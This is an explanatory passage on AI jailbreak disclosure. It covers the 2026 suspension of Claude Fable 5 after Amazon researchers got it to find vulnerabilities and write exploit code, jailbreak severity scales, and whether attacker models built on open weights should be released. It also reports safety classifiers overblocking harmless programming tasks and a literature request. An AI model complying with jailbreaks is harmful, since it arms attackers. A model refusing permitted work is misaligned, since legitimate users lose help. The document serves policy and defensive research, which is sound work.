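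### Why jailbreaks fit the routine badly

The bookshop's programmer can correct the faulty line of code and check that the addresses are now private, but a jailbreak rarely has such a definite fix. The developer can train a classifier to recognise the technique, but the next person may word the request in a way nobody anticipated. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) reports that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, has published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. A fix can still make the next jailbreak much harder to find.

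Google argues that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, and gives this as a reason not to run a disclosure program for jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

Fixing a jailbreak can also make the product worse for honest users. Suppose a classifier checks a million ordinary programming requests a day, and a stricter setting wrongly blocks another 0.5% of them. That is 5,000 more ordinary requests blocked each day, perhaps to stop a handful of dangerous ones. A tester and a developer could reasonably disagree about whether this counts as a fix.

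The same jailbreak may work on several companies' models. One study found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. A tester who tells only one company, then publishes after that company's fix, leaves the others exposed. A fix to an open-weight model doesn't reach the copies people have already downloaded, so a business whose chatbot uses the old version stays exposed until it updates.

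Software companies and testers can discuss a flaw's seriousness using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. Jailbreaks have no accepted equivalent. Developers grade jailbreak reports themselves, often against unpublished criteria, and they have a reason to grade low because a serious jailbreak embarrasses them. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many developers before release. He and Barton-Cooper write that, despite FAR.AI's contacts with developers, developers dispute the severity of findings and decide alone when to update their safeguards.

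### Where a tester can send a report

A year after proposing the safe harbor, Longpre and another group of co-authors published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). The paper proposes a standard flaw report, so that developers can reproduce and sort findings more easily, and shared infrastructure to send each report to everyone the flaw might affect. For the bookshop's chatbot, a useful report might give the model version, the date, the full conversation, the number of attempts that worked and the rule the chatbot broke. Without the version and the number of attempts, the shop couldn't tell a flaw it had already fixed from one that appears once in 500 tries.

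Part of the shared channel now exists. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's existing process. The tool is at an early stage, and developers can ignore it.

Most other reporting routes are poor. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete way to report a jailbreak, and their bounties for biological and chemical jailbreaks come with the confidentiality terms described earlier. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programs they have. Google instead offers a thumbs-down button, which has no space to explain a method and gives no acknowledgement. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon. He received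 only an automated reply.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a jailbreak report reached the US government and led to a commercial model being taken off the market. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that both run on the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and provided Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program.

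Anthropic said that the US government, the UK's AISI and others had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before the launch and nobody had found a universal jailbreak, although they had found lesser ones. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agentic tasks within days.

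Researchers at Amazon then got past the safeguards. Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one.

Accounts differ on who heard about the jailbreak first. The Miami Herald's *Anthropic launches new safety classifier to block jailbreak technique Amazon flagged* (2026) states that Amazon, Anthropic's largest outside investor, went to the Commerce Department rather than to Anthropic, which would reverse the usual order of disclosure. CNAS writes that the department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access, which implies that Anthropic already knew. Anthropic's public statements don't settle the point.

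At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. CNAS describes the directive as the first use of such powers to restrict an AI model.

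Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to Fable 5. Its other models stayed available. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogged about the announcement in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, had a script that sent the model a greeting about once a minute. The script stopped getting responses at 9:59 pm, just over four and a half hours after the directive arrived.

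Two weeks of negotiation followed. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that on June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company of "significant progress". The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1. Lutnick announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

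### Two assessments of one finding

The government treated the jailbreak as a threat to national security but gave little public explanation. Anthropic said that the letter contained no specific details of the concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. According to CNAS, the administration said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". CNAS judged on June 26 that the jailbreak's severity was still in dispute.

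Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day as the order, the company wrote that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It later reported that, in fuller tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

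If those results are right, the jailbreak's marginal risk was close to zero. The order also couldn't have kept the ability from foreigners, because Kimi comes from a Chinese company.

However, Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had a commercial interest in getting the product back on sale. It says that CAISI tested the safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong, but that doesn't confirm what the other models could do. Anthropic's description of the finding as routine defensive work also seems inconsistent with its own rules. In July, it published a list of the cyber activities that Fable 5's classifiers cover. Finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find is classed as low risk, while developing exploits is classed as high risk, and Anthropic says it blocks their automatic generation. The single demonstration seems to belong in the high-risk group, however simple it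 was.

The best argument for the government's caution is that a demonstration establishes only the minimum a method can achieve. Amazon's researchers showed what they got from the model, but their method might have got more, and the underlying model was Mythos. Anthropic answers that it deliberately sets its classifiers to block many harmless requests close to the dangerous ones, as a safety margin. A narrow jailbreak may enter this margin without reaching anything dangerous. That is plausible, but confirming it would require pushing the same method towards more dangerous tasks and recording where it failed. The public accounts describe no such test.

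### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the user sees a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable 5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that users had already complained about overblocking, and that the new classifier rejects harmless programming tasks more often. The classifier can also hinder safety research. When Resilient Cyber's writer asked Fable 5 for recent literature on jailbreaks, it passed the conversation to Opus 4.8.

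The company also made several commitments to the government:

- For models that substantially advance abilities relevant to national security, designated agencies get early access to the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic's engineers to help test them.
- When Anthropic identifies a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, it will investigate quickly, notify the government and share the new safeguards for independent testing.
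- Agencies will see its threat reports before publication, and Anthropic will join a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.
- Anthropic will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government tests.

The most useful result for outside testers is a HackerOne channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anthropic promised that a team would watch its main reporting channels around the clock. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a nondisclosure agreement, publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and send it to other affected developers. These terms are close to those for disclosing vulnerabilities in ordinary software.

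Submissions to Anthropic's channel for reporting jailbreaks reportedly earn no money. El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), a post on a Spanish security blog, calls the channel a bug bounty, but Anthropic's announcement mentions no reward. Testers should check that the channel's rules authorise the testing as well as the report, because Anthropic's usage policy still bans unauthorised jailbreaking.

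### Rating a jailbreak

Anthropic blamed part of the dispute on the lack of an agreed scale for jailbreak severity. In July it published an early draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Its five levels are informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

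An assessor scores the jailbreak on four things. Capability gain is how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. Breadth is the number of targets or tasks it works on. Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of it. The four scores add up to an initial level, which assessors can raise at their discretion but can't lower.

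They need the discretion because adding scores can hide an extreme score. A jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 for everything else has the same total as one that scores 1 on every axis. Yet the first might have revealed a critical, unknown flaw in software that millions of companies use. Anthropic cites such a case as a reason to raise the level.

If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops at CJS-0. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would score CJS-0, however widely the technique worked. If the government had evidence of a real gain, the other three scores would matter too. The dispute over Fable 5 was therefore mostly about capability gain.

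Capability gain also depends on when the jailbreak is used. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw before then would have been severe. Today it would give an attacker nothing new, because scanners and existing models can already find the flaw, as SecurityBrief UK notes in its account of the draft. Open-weight models soon catch up on cyber tasks, so a serious jailbreak of a closed model could drop to CJS-0 within a year even if no one fixes it.

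Other groups have proposed their own measures. CNAS published four different axes a few days before Anthropic announced its criteria, and 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* counts how many models and vendors a technique affects. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* finds the framework strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft but could not confirm that Anthropic contributed to it.

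| What the assessor asks | Anthropic | Frontier Model Forum | CNAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the attacker gain? | Capability gain | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many tasks does it work on? | Breadth | Capability scope | Universality |
| How much effort does an attack take? | Ease of weaponisation | Ease of deployment | Not scored separately |
| How easily can others get the technique? | Discoverability | Ease of discovery | Diffusion |
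| Does it last through long conversations and agentic tasks? | Not scored separately | Not scored separately | Depth |

The Forum grades each component from zero to three and combines the grades into a rating from low to critical. It is taking comments on the framework until December 21 and advises against relying on it before then. Kumari writes in *Explained* that the framework is meant to provide a common way to measure attempts to bypass cybersecurity safeguards, so even a finished version would leave biological and chemical jailbreaks without a shared scale.

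Resilient Cyber warns that the industry could repeat its mistakes with CVSS. For years, US agencies set repair deadlines mainly by CVSS scores, which take no account of whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or what the affected machine does. The government has since replaced that approach. A jailbreak score could mislead in the same way, because the same technique is far more dangerous against an agent that controls a company's servers than against a customer-service chatbot. The writer also doubts that outsiders will trust a scale that AI developers maintain for their own products, and would prefer to see it at an independent body such as OWASP, a software security organisation. (The writer is a founding member of OWASP's rival scoring project.)

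### What a report can now cost a developer

The main risk to a developer from a jailbreak report used to be embarrassment. In June, one report led to the worldwide withdrawal of Anthropic's leading public model, eleven days after the company had confidentially filed for a possible stock market listing. Businesses that had built the model into their systems lost access to it without notice.

A threat of that size can make a developer act faster. Anthropic produced a new classifier, a public reporting channel and the outline of a severity scale in less than three weeks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave contrast the open cyber channel with Anthropic's closed biology program and conclude that outside pressure, rather than the severity of the risk, explains the difference. Pressure probably mattered, but so might the kind of information involved. Security researchers have long published flaws once they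 are fixed, whereas instructions for a biological weapon stay dangerous after the developer fixes the jailbreak that produced them.

The same threat gives developers a reason to avoid learning about flaws. Legal scholars had already warned in 2024 that companies might not document their models' risks, because the records could help someone prove negligence. Developers can't stop outsiders from finding jailbreaks, but they can decide whether to answer their emails and which testers to give internal access. After June, they have more reason to prefer testers whose contracts require them to report to the company first and publish only with its consent.

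Developers have not shut testers out so far. After the suspension, Anthropic promised government agencies more access, and in the autumn both it and OpenAI agreed to embedded evaluators. But the Hugging Face attack happened in between, so those agreements are weak evidence of the Fable 5 order's effect.

Testers whose reports a developer ignores now have an incentive to go to a government, because they know it can get a response within hours. A competitor could use the same route to damage a rival. There is no evidence that Amazon had this motive, but the possibility is a good reason for officials to check a report before acting on it.

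CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency run a permanent process for handling jailbreaks. They would receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak, test it on models across the industry, rate its severity and choose a proportionate response, from a patch to a complete shutdown. Anthropic likewise accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law.

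Such a process would help developers and the public if it were fast. Developers would have less to fear from testers if a minor finding could not shut down their products, and officials could still act quickly on a severe one. A first comparison with other models can be done quickly, since Anthropic reported the results of one on the day the order arrived. CAISI could run the same comparison before the Commerce Department sends a letter.

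## Should attack tools built on open weights be shared or restricted?

A tester who has reported a jailbreak privately still has to decide what to publish. Suppose a university team has fine-tuned an open-weight model to write test requests, and this attacker model has made several commercial chatbots break their rules. The team could publish only its success rates, or it could also release the attacker model or any of the materials it used or produced. Some of these would mostly help other scientists, but others could also help criminals.

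| What the team could release | Value to other researchers | Value to a misuser |
|---|---|---|
| A finding, such as the success rate of a broad class of attack | Tells developers where to look, but nobody can check it | Usually low, though it may identify the weakest product |
| A test set of prohibited requests | Lets others compare models on the same questions | Low, because a request alone doesn't get past a safeguard |
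| Evaluation software that sends requests and scores replies | Lets others repeat the measurement and test their own products | Moderate; saves programming |
| Working attack code | Lets others repeat the attack and try defences against it | High for someone with the skill to run it |
| Successful prompts | Lets others check the scoring and train models to refuse | High for anyone who can paste text, until developers block them |
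| A trained attacker model | Lets others repeat the experiment exactly and study what the attacker learned | Potentially the highest, because it can write new prompts when the old ones stop working |

A successful prompt is dangerous immediately but may not be for long. If the team published the sentence that made the bookshop's chatbot name the murderer, any customer could paste it in that evening, but the shop could block it the next morning. A customer with the attacker model could then use it to generate another sentence, or fine-tune the model against the shop's new filter.

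Releasing one item can also undo the protection gained by withholding another. Anyone with the training code, a suitable base model and access to a target could train a similar attack model, so publishing the code but keeping the weights only makes such a model harder to get. If training takes $300 of computing and some experience, withholding the weights will stop casual users but not an organised gang. Withholding the successful prompts achieves even less if the team releases the model that generated them.

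### What researchers release now

Large companies publish general-purpose evaluation software. Microsoft's *Python Risk Identification Tool for generative AI (PyRIT)* is an open-source framework that helps security professionals and engineers find risks in AI systems. NVIDIA's *garak* is a free scanner that probes a model for jailbreaks, data leaks and other weaknesses. The company says it made garak open source to "lift the LLM security poverty line", meaning that organisations that can't afford specialist testers should still be able to test their systems.

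Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) uses an auditor model to hold long conversations with a target model and a judge to score the transcripts for behaviour such as deception or cooperation with misuse. Anthropic released Petri with 111 sample instructions because it wanted more people to audit models. The package contains no specially trained attacker. In Anthropic's trial, ordinary commercial models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 served as the auditor, so their providers could have monitored the work.

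Researchers who attack models tend to withhold some of their material. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models for MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks. They sent each model 264 prohibited requests, first as written and then disguised with known jailbreak techniques. The disguises raised the average rate of unsafe replies from 11.08% to 18.65%. The researchers withhold the attack prompts, the templates, the code and even the names of the techniques, but authorised auditors and trusted researchers can examine them under controlled conditions. They judged each item by the worst harm it could realistically cause, because published material cannot be recalled.

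Maple and colleagues also withhold each model's results on each subject, partly because they cannot yet give proper margins of error. For weapons of mass harm, they expect never to publish anything more detailed than an average across models. They expect to publish each model's results on child sexual exploitation once the measurements are good enough, because child-safety experts told them organisations working against such exploitation would find the figures valuable.

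*REPRO* (2026) describes an automated red-teaming program. The researchers released the program's source code, strategy library, starting prompts and judge settings. They withheld the full collection of successful attacks but will give it to any company whose models they tested. They point out that other people can use the code to generate their own attacks. Withholding the collection therefore protects mainly against people who can't run the program or pay for its requests.

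*ADVERSA* (2026) reports tests of products from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The public version omits the prompts that worked, because their exact wording could help attackers more than it would help research, but researchers can request them. Nobody warned the three companies before publication. The stated reason was that the general techniques were already well known. These two decisions are hard to reconcile, because if the exact wording is useful enough to hide from attackers, the companies could probably have used it too.

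A project can also release weights that add very little risk. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) came with its code and several small models of up to a billion parameters, but not the models' replies. These models were the test targets, and anyone with enough computing power could train similar ones from public data.

### The case for sharing

Other scientists need an attack's details to check whether it works as reported. People who submit attacks to JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, must share them openly, according to Maple and colleagues. Secrecy makes MLCommons's results harder to explain. Three of the eight models it tested gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues suggest that these models might be robust, might have failed to understand the disguised requests, or might have refused because the requests looked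 like jailbreaks. The judge might also have made mistakes. Outsiders could begin to separate these explanations by reading the prompts and replies, but they need permission to see them. Maple and colleagues describe only one review of the attack code, by a member organisation of MLCommons.

Small developers benefit from shared attack tools because they can't afford their own red teams. Suppose a company of three people adapts an open-weight model to answer questions for a chain of pharmacies. Tse and colleagues warn that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, so the original developer's safety report may no longer apply. With a free scanner, the company can at least test its altered model against known attacks. Developers can also train models on successful jailbreaks to make them refuse similar requests. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls this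 approach promising in its discussion of JailbreakBench, and predicts that easier comparison of attacks and defences will lead to stronger defences.

Public tools also make testers less dependent on the companies they test. Anthropic has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, so that people would see Petri's results as neutral. The latest version of Petri lets users change the auditor and the target separately. Critics of Anthropic can run it without being accepted into one of the company's programs, although they would still need permission to test Claude for jailbreaks.

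Some researchers argue that attackers already have what they need. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* points out that the code for most jailbreaking attacks is public. *REPRO* likewise argues that its program will do more good than harm, because manual red-teaming and simpler automated methods are widely available. This is a good defence of a tool that packages old attacks but a weaker defence of a new one, because a team that says its tool beats every public one can't also say that releasing it gives criminals nothing new.

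### The case for restricting

A ready-made tool lets people do things they couldn't do by themselves. Maple and colleagues think a researcher should ask whether a release merely documents a weakness or makes it materially easier to exploit. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives a real example of the second kind. People fine-tuned open image generators to make sexual images of particular people without their consent, and the published models were much easier for non-experts to use than older tools such as Photoshop.

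Kapoor and colleagues thought it generally infeasible to stop the spread of the underlying image generators, but called a crackdown on the specially tailored versions "feasible and warranted". A trained attacker model is also a specially tailored version of a public model, so someone could favour open weights in general and still want to restrict attacker models. The comparison is imperfect, because defenders have a legitimate use for them.

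A team that misjudges the danger can't recall the weights, and many systems will stay vulnerable because businesses can keep running old copies of an open-weight model after its developer has fixed it. Maple and colleagues therefore consider publication especially risky for attacks on open-weight models.

Another reason to restrict attack tools, besides criminal misuse, is that developers could train a model on published test prompts, or optimise it against a published judge, and raise its score without making it safer. Publishing only some of the prompts partly solves this. MLCommons's general safety benchmark, AILuminate, has more than 24,000 prompts in each supported language, divided between a public practice set and a private official one. This works well for test sets but not for attacker models, which are unusable if only partly released.

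### What would releasing the attacker add?

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues designed a six-step framework for estimating the marginal risk of open models: identify the threat, describe the existing risk, describe the existing defences, look for evidence of added risk, consider how easily people could defend against it, and state the uncertainties and assumptions. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and judged six incomplete. Those six could still be correct, but none was enough by itself to show that open models had increased the risk to society.

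The university team can use the same steps for its attacker. To identify the threat, it needs to say who might misuse the model and how. Zhang proposes describing these people by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the subject, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time. The team might consider a fraudster who works alone, can follow installation instructions, and has $500, one rented processor and three weeks. It should analyse a state intelligence agency separately because the agency could train its own attacker.

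The existing risk is what this fraudster can already do with free software and ordinary open-weight models. The existing defences include the target's refusals, its classifiers, and the provider's monitoring, which may detect hundreds of similar requests from one account. The team shouldn't assume that these defences are strong just because the target is closed, since Kapoor and colleagues warn against treating closed models as intrinsically safer without examining their safeguards.

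To measure the added risk, the team could send 100 prohibited requests to a current chatbot twice, first using free software with an untrained open-weight model and then using the trained attacker. Suppose the first method gets useful answers to 6 requests, and the second gets useful answers to those 6 and 24 more. Suppose also that a downloadable model with its refusals removed answers 20 of those 24 equally well. A fraudster who can run the attacker can probably run that model too, so releasing the attacker would give him only four answers he couldn't otherwise get, though even four could be too many if they were about weapons.

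The calculation changes if the fraudster wants something that only the target has. Suppose the bookshop's assistant can read customer records, and he wants it to reveal customers' addresses. No downloadable model contains those addresses, so the comparison with an unrestricted model is irrelevant, and all 24 additional successes would count. An attacker model may therefore greatly increase the harm people can do to businesses that use AI, even if it adds little to what they can learn from AI.

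In the fifth step, the team would estimate how quickly developers could use the attacker to improve their defences. Developers might train a filter on its output and cut its successes from 30 in 100 to 8, though it would still succeed 30 times in 100 against old copies of an open-weight target. In the final step, the team would write down what could make these estimates wrong. For example, the team may have tested only three chatbots, or a better base model might make the attacker much stronger.

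The baseline is the weakest part of this method. Zhang notes that marginal risk is hard to interpret because people must agree on what to compare a model with, which is often difficult. Each release also becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten teams in turn publish tools that are each 10% more successful than the last, every team can truthfully say that it added little, but the tenth tool will succeed about 2.6 times as often as the tool that existed before the first release (1.1¹⁰). A team should therefore compare its attacker with tools from a year or two ago as well as with the newest.

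Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't settle the decision, since it doesn't weigh a release's benefits against its risks, cover unforeseen dangers, or get the people involved to coordinate. They do allow other baselines, including a more restricted release. Besides comparing publication with secrecy, the team can therefore ask how much more risk public weights would create than letting approved users send requests to the attacker on the university's server.

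### How far the Metasploit comparison goes

Defenders of sharing often compare these tools with Metasploit, a free program that penetration testers use to break into computer systems with the owners' permission. Metasploit includes ready-made attacks on known software flaws. The project page *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* describes garak as doing somewhat similar things for language models.

The comparison partly supports sharing. A shop that has installed a security update can use Metasploit to check that the old attack no longer works, and a company can use garak in much the same way after changing a filter. Both tools can also damage systems whose owners haven't agreed to a test. *garak* (2024), the paper that introduced the scanner, therefore says that people should use it only with proper authorisation. It concedes that the release may at first help malicious users, but predicts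 that security will improve overall when people report the weaknesses they find. It also notes that published attacks have motivated research into defences in ordinary computer security.

That history is encouraging, but Metasploit's survival doesn't prove that releasing such a tool is harmless. Kapoor and colleagues count Metasploit as part of the existing risk of cyberattacks, because sophisticated attackers also use automated tools to find vulnerabilities. In February 2024 they judged the marginal risk of using open models for this purpose to be low, but criminals and spies were not yet known to be running AI agents in real intrusions.

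The comparison with Metasploit fails most clearly over repairs. A Metasploit attack usually exploits a flaw in particular versions of a program, and it stops working once the owner installs the update that fixes it. Developers can seldom fix the weakness behind a jailbreak so completely, and an attacker model can try something else when its first attempt fails.

Penetration testers can usually act on what they find, because their client controls the computers. A bookshop that rents a closed model can add a filter, give the assistant access to fewer records or complain to the provider, but the main repair is to retrain the model, and only the provider can decide to do that.

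The results are also harder to interpret. A penetration tester who gets into a server can prove it by opening a file. A jailbreak may work on one attempt in 50, and a judge then has to decide whether the reply was harmful. A company that runs a scanner once and sees no failures may therefore feel safer than it should.

For these reasons, Metasploit is a fairly good precedent for garak and PyRIT but a poor one for a model trained to defeat current safeguards. In ordinary security, such a model would be closer to a program that finds new flaws in any software it is given and writes the attacks itself.

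### Arrangements between publication and secrecy

The team could share its attack tool with only some people, or share only part of its work. Either option would withhold something from people who might have a good reason to want it.

| Arrangement | Main cost | How well it can be enforced | Who is excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed release | Slower replication, and work to coordinate with developers | Well before release, not at all afterwards | Everyone for a while, including small developers nobody thought to warn |
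| Vetted downloads | Staff time to check applicants | Poorly after the first leak | Independent researchers and people in unsupported countries |
| Hosted use without weights | Processors, monitoring and support for as long as the service runs | Fairly well, since the host can close accounts | People who need to inspect the attacker or keep their tests private |
| Results with redacted prompts | Readers can't check the scoring | Very well, if nobody shares the originals | Anyone who wants to repeat the attack |
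| Review by a conference or institute | Experts' time, and a delay | Depends on whether the team has agreed to obey | People without links to the reviewers |

Delaying release works better for an attack prompt than for an attacker model. If a developer can block the prompt within a month, a month's delay prevents much of the harm. An attacker model, though, may still work against the developer's next product. Before releasing the model's weights, the team should test it on chatbots released since it finished training, and keep the weights private if its success rate hasn't fallen much.

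Even if every recipient is vetted, one careless recipient can leak the weights. If each has a 1% chance of leaking them, sharing with three laboratories creates about a 3% risk of a leak, and sharing with 50 creates a risk of about 39% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's release of LLaMA 1 in March 2023 as evidence that restrictions on who may use a model are hard to enforce. A licence doesn't solve the problem either. Özcan and colleagues describe allegations that people used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes even though the licence prohibited it.

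Hosting gives the team more control because the weights stay on the university's server, where the university can log use and close an account. Approved testers send the attacker a description of the target's behaviour and receive test requests. At the February 2024 price of $1.80 an hour that Kapoor and colleagues give for one graphics processor, running one all year would cost about $15,800, excluding staff. Users could still save the attacker's output and train a copy on it. They would also have to let the university see what they were testing, which a company with an unreleased product might refuse to do.

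Redaction takes little effort and works best when the claim doesn't depend on exact wording. A paper can report that a product answered 12 of 200 requests and describe the broad type of attack. But if critics suspect that the judge counted harmless replies as failures, the authors will have to show somebody the unredacted text. ADVERSA offers it to researchers on request. This takes less work than a formal vetting system, but one author has to decide which strangers are genuine researchers.

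A conference can reject a paper or require redactions, but it can't stop the researchers from posting their code elsewhere, and they may have posted it before the paper was reviewed. A government institute could do more if it tested the attack tool against current products and advised the researchers. Toh and Jain favour letting independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, decide how widely people may use an AI system. They write that developers can decide faster, but nobody independently verifies their decisions. Legal thresholds, in their view, have authority but are slow and coarse.

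Hosted access seems the best starting point for an attacker model that clearly beats public tools against current products, because the team can still publish the weights later if the danger turns out to be small. The case for hosting is weaker for evaluation software built from known attacks, because that software adds little danger and hosting would exclude many of the developers who need it most.

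### Government policy on open weights

Governments have focused on powerful general-purpose models. Apart from laws on supplying hacking tools, they have mostly let researchers decide what to do with attack tools built on those models.

US policy has moved from monitoring open weights to encouraging them. A 2023 executive order by President Biden set reporting requirements for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In 2024, according to Toh and Jain, the federal agency NTIA concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. It recommended that the government develop the capacity to monitor the risks and act if models became more capable. President Trump rescinded the executive order in January 2025. His administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, encouraged open-source and open-weight AI and left developers to decide whether to release their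 models.

The NTIA's conclusion was a judgement about the evidence in 2024, not a finding that open weights are safe. Zhang writes that the NTIA and AISI have recognised restrictions on public release as one of the strongest available safeguards, but that there is no clear mechanism for deciding when to use them.

The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some of its obligations, but not from the stricter duties for models with systemic risk, which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The university's attacker would probably fall far below that threshold. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens would take about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations, roughly a two-millionth of the threshold. Even training the base model on 15 trillion tokens would have taken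 about 7 × 10²³ operations, or 7% of the threshold.

A computing threshold is a reasonable way to find models with broad abilities, but it works poorly for small models trained for one dangerous task. The EU's voluntary code of practice is a more useful example for developers of attack tools. According to Özcan and colleagues, it encourages developers of open-weight models to add safeguards before release, document the model clearly and tell downstream users about the risks.

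Newer measures still focus mostly on getting information from developers. Zhang reports that California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to disclose how they manage risks. China's 2023 rules cover both open and closed generative AI services, but Özcan and colleagues found that the rules dealt mainly with issues such as content control, intellectual property and users' rights. Tse and colleagues report that TC260, a Chinese standards body, now recommends that developers and open-source communities work together to disclose risks, define prohibited uses and clarify security duties.

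The US order that led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 was much more forceful, but it worked because Anthropic could switch the model off. A similar order would have little effect on an attacker model that people had already downloaded.

Toh and Jain's September 2026 proposal would reach smaller tools because it considers purpose and autonomy as well as computing power. It would put any system offered for research in at least the middle of three tiers. Less capable systems in that tier could still have open weights, while more capable ones might require registration, identity checks and monitoring. Auditors and red-teamers would have a separate way to get access to systems in the upper two tiers. A regulator would have to judge how capable an attacker model is, which is the hardest decision about such a model.

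### What the disagreement turns on

Much of the disagreement about sharing is over facts that researchers could measure. The harm a release adds depends on what it lets people do that older tools and unrestricted models don't. A team could test this before publishing and report the result alongside the success rate. Critics of the release could then point to the four answers unavailable elsewhere, or to the customer records, instead of arguing about openness in general.

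How quickly a weakness is repaired depends heavily on the slowest users. Suppose 1,000 businesses run chatbots with the same weakness. 600 rent a model from a provider that needs 20 days to fix it, and 400 run their own copies and take 180 days on average to update. If the team publishes its attacker without warning, the businesses will be exposed for a total of 84,000 chatbot-days (600 × 20 + 400 × 180). Warning the provider 20 days in advance removes only 12,000 of those, or 14%. To do much better, the team would have to reach the other 400 businesses, and there may be no list of them.

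Some jailbreaks work on several companies' models, but *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* found that a jailbreak that worked on one small model might fail on another trained separately with the same data recipe. If that is also true of large commercial models, a published prompt will often be useless against products other than the one its author tested. An attacker model that generates prompts could adjust to each product, so researchers who release the model but withhold its prompts may be withholding the less dangerous of the two. Results from small models aren't enough to establish this, but a team can test it by running the attacker on products that had no part in its training.

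Attackers can often use a new tool before defenders have finished responding. A fraudster needs only one success, while a developer must study the failures, train a filter, check that it doesn't block too many honest customers and install it. Giving defenders the tool first would reduce this advantage. But if the team gives it only to the largest AI companies, the three people building the pharmacy chatbot will get it on the same day as the fraudster, although they have the least help and may take the longest to respond. An early-access scheme should include small developers, even though checking their identities takes more work than sending the weights to a few well-known laboratories.
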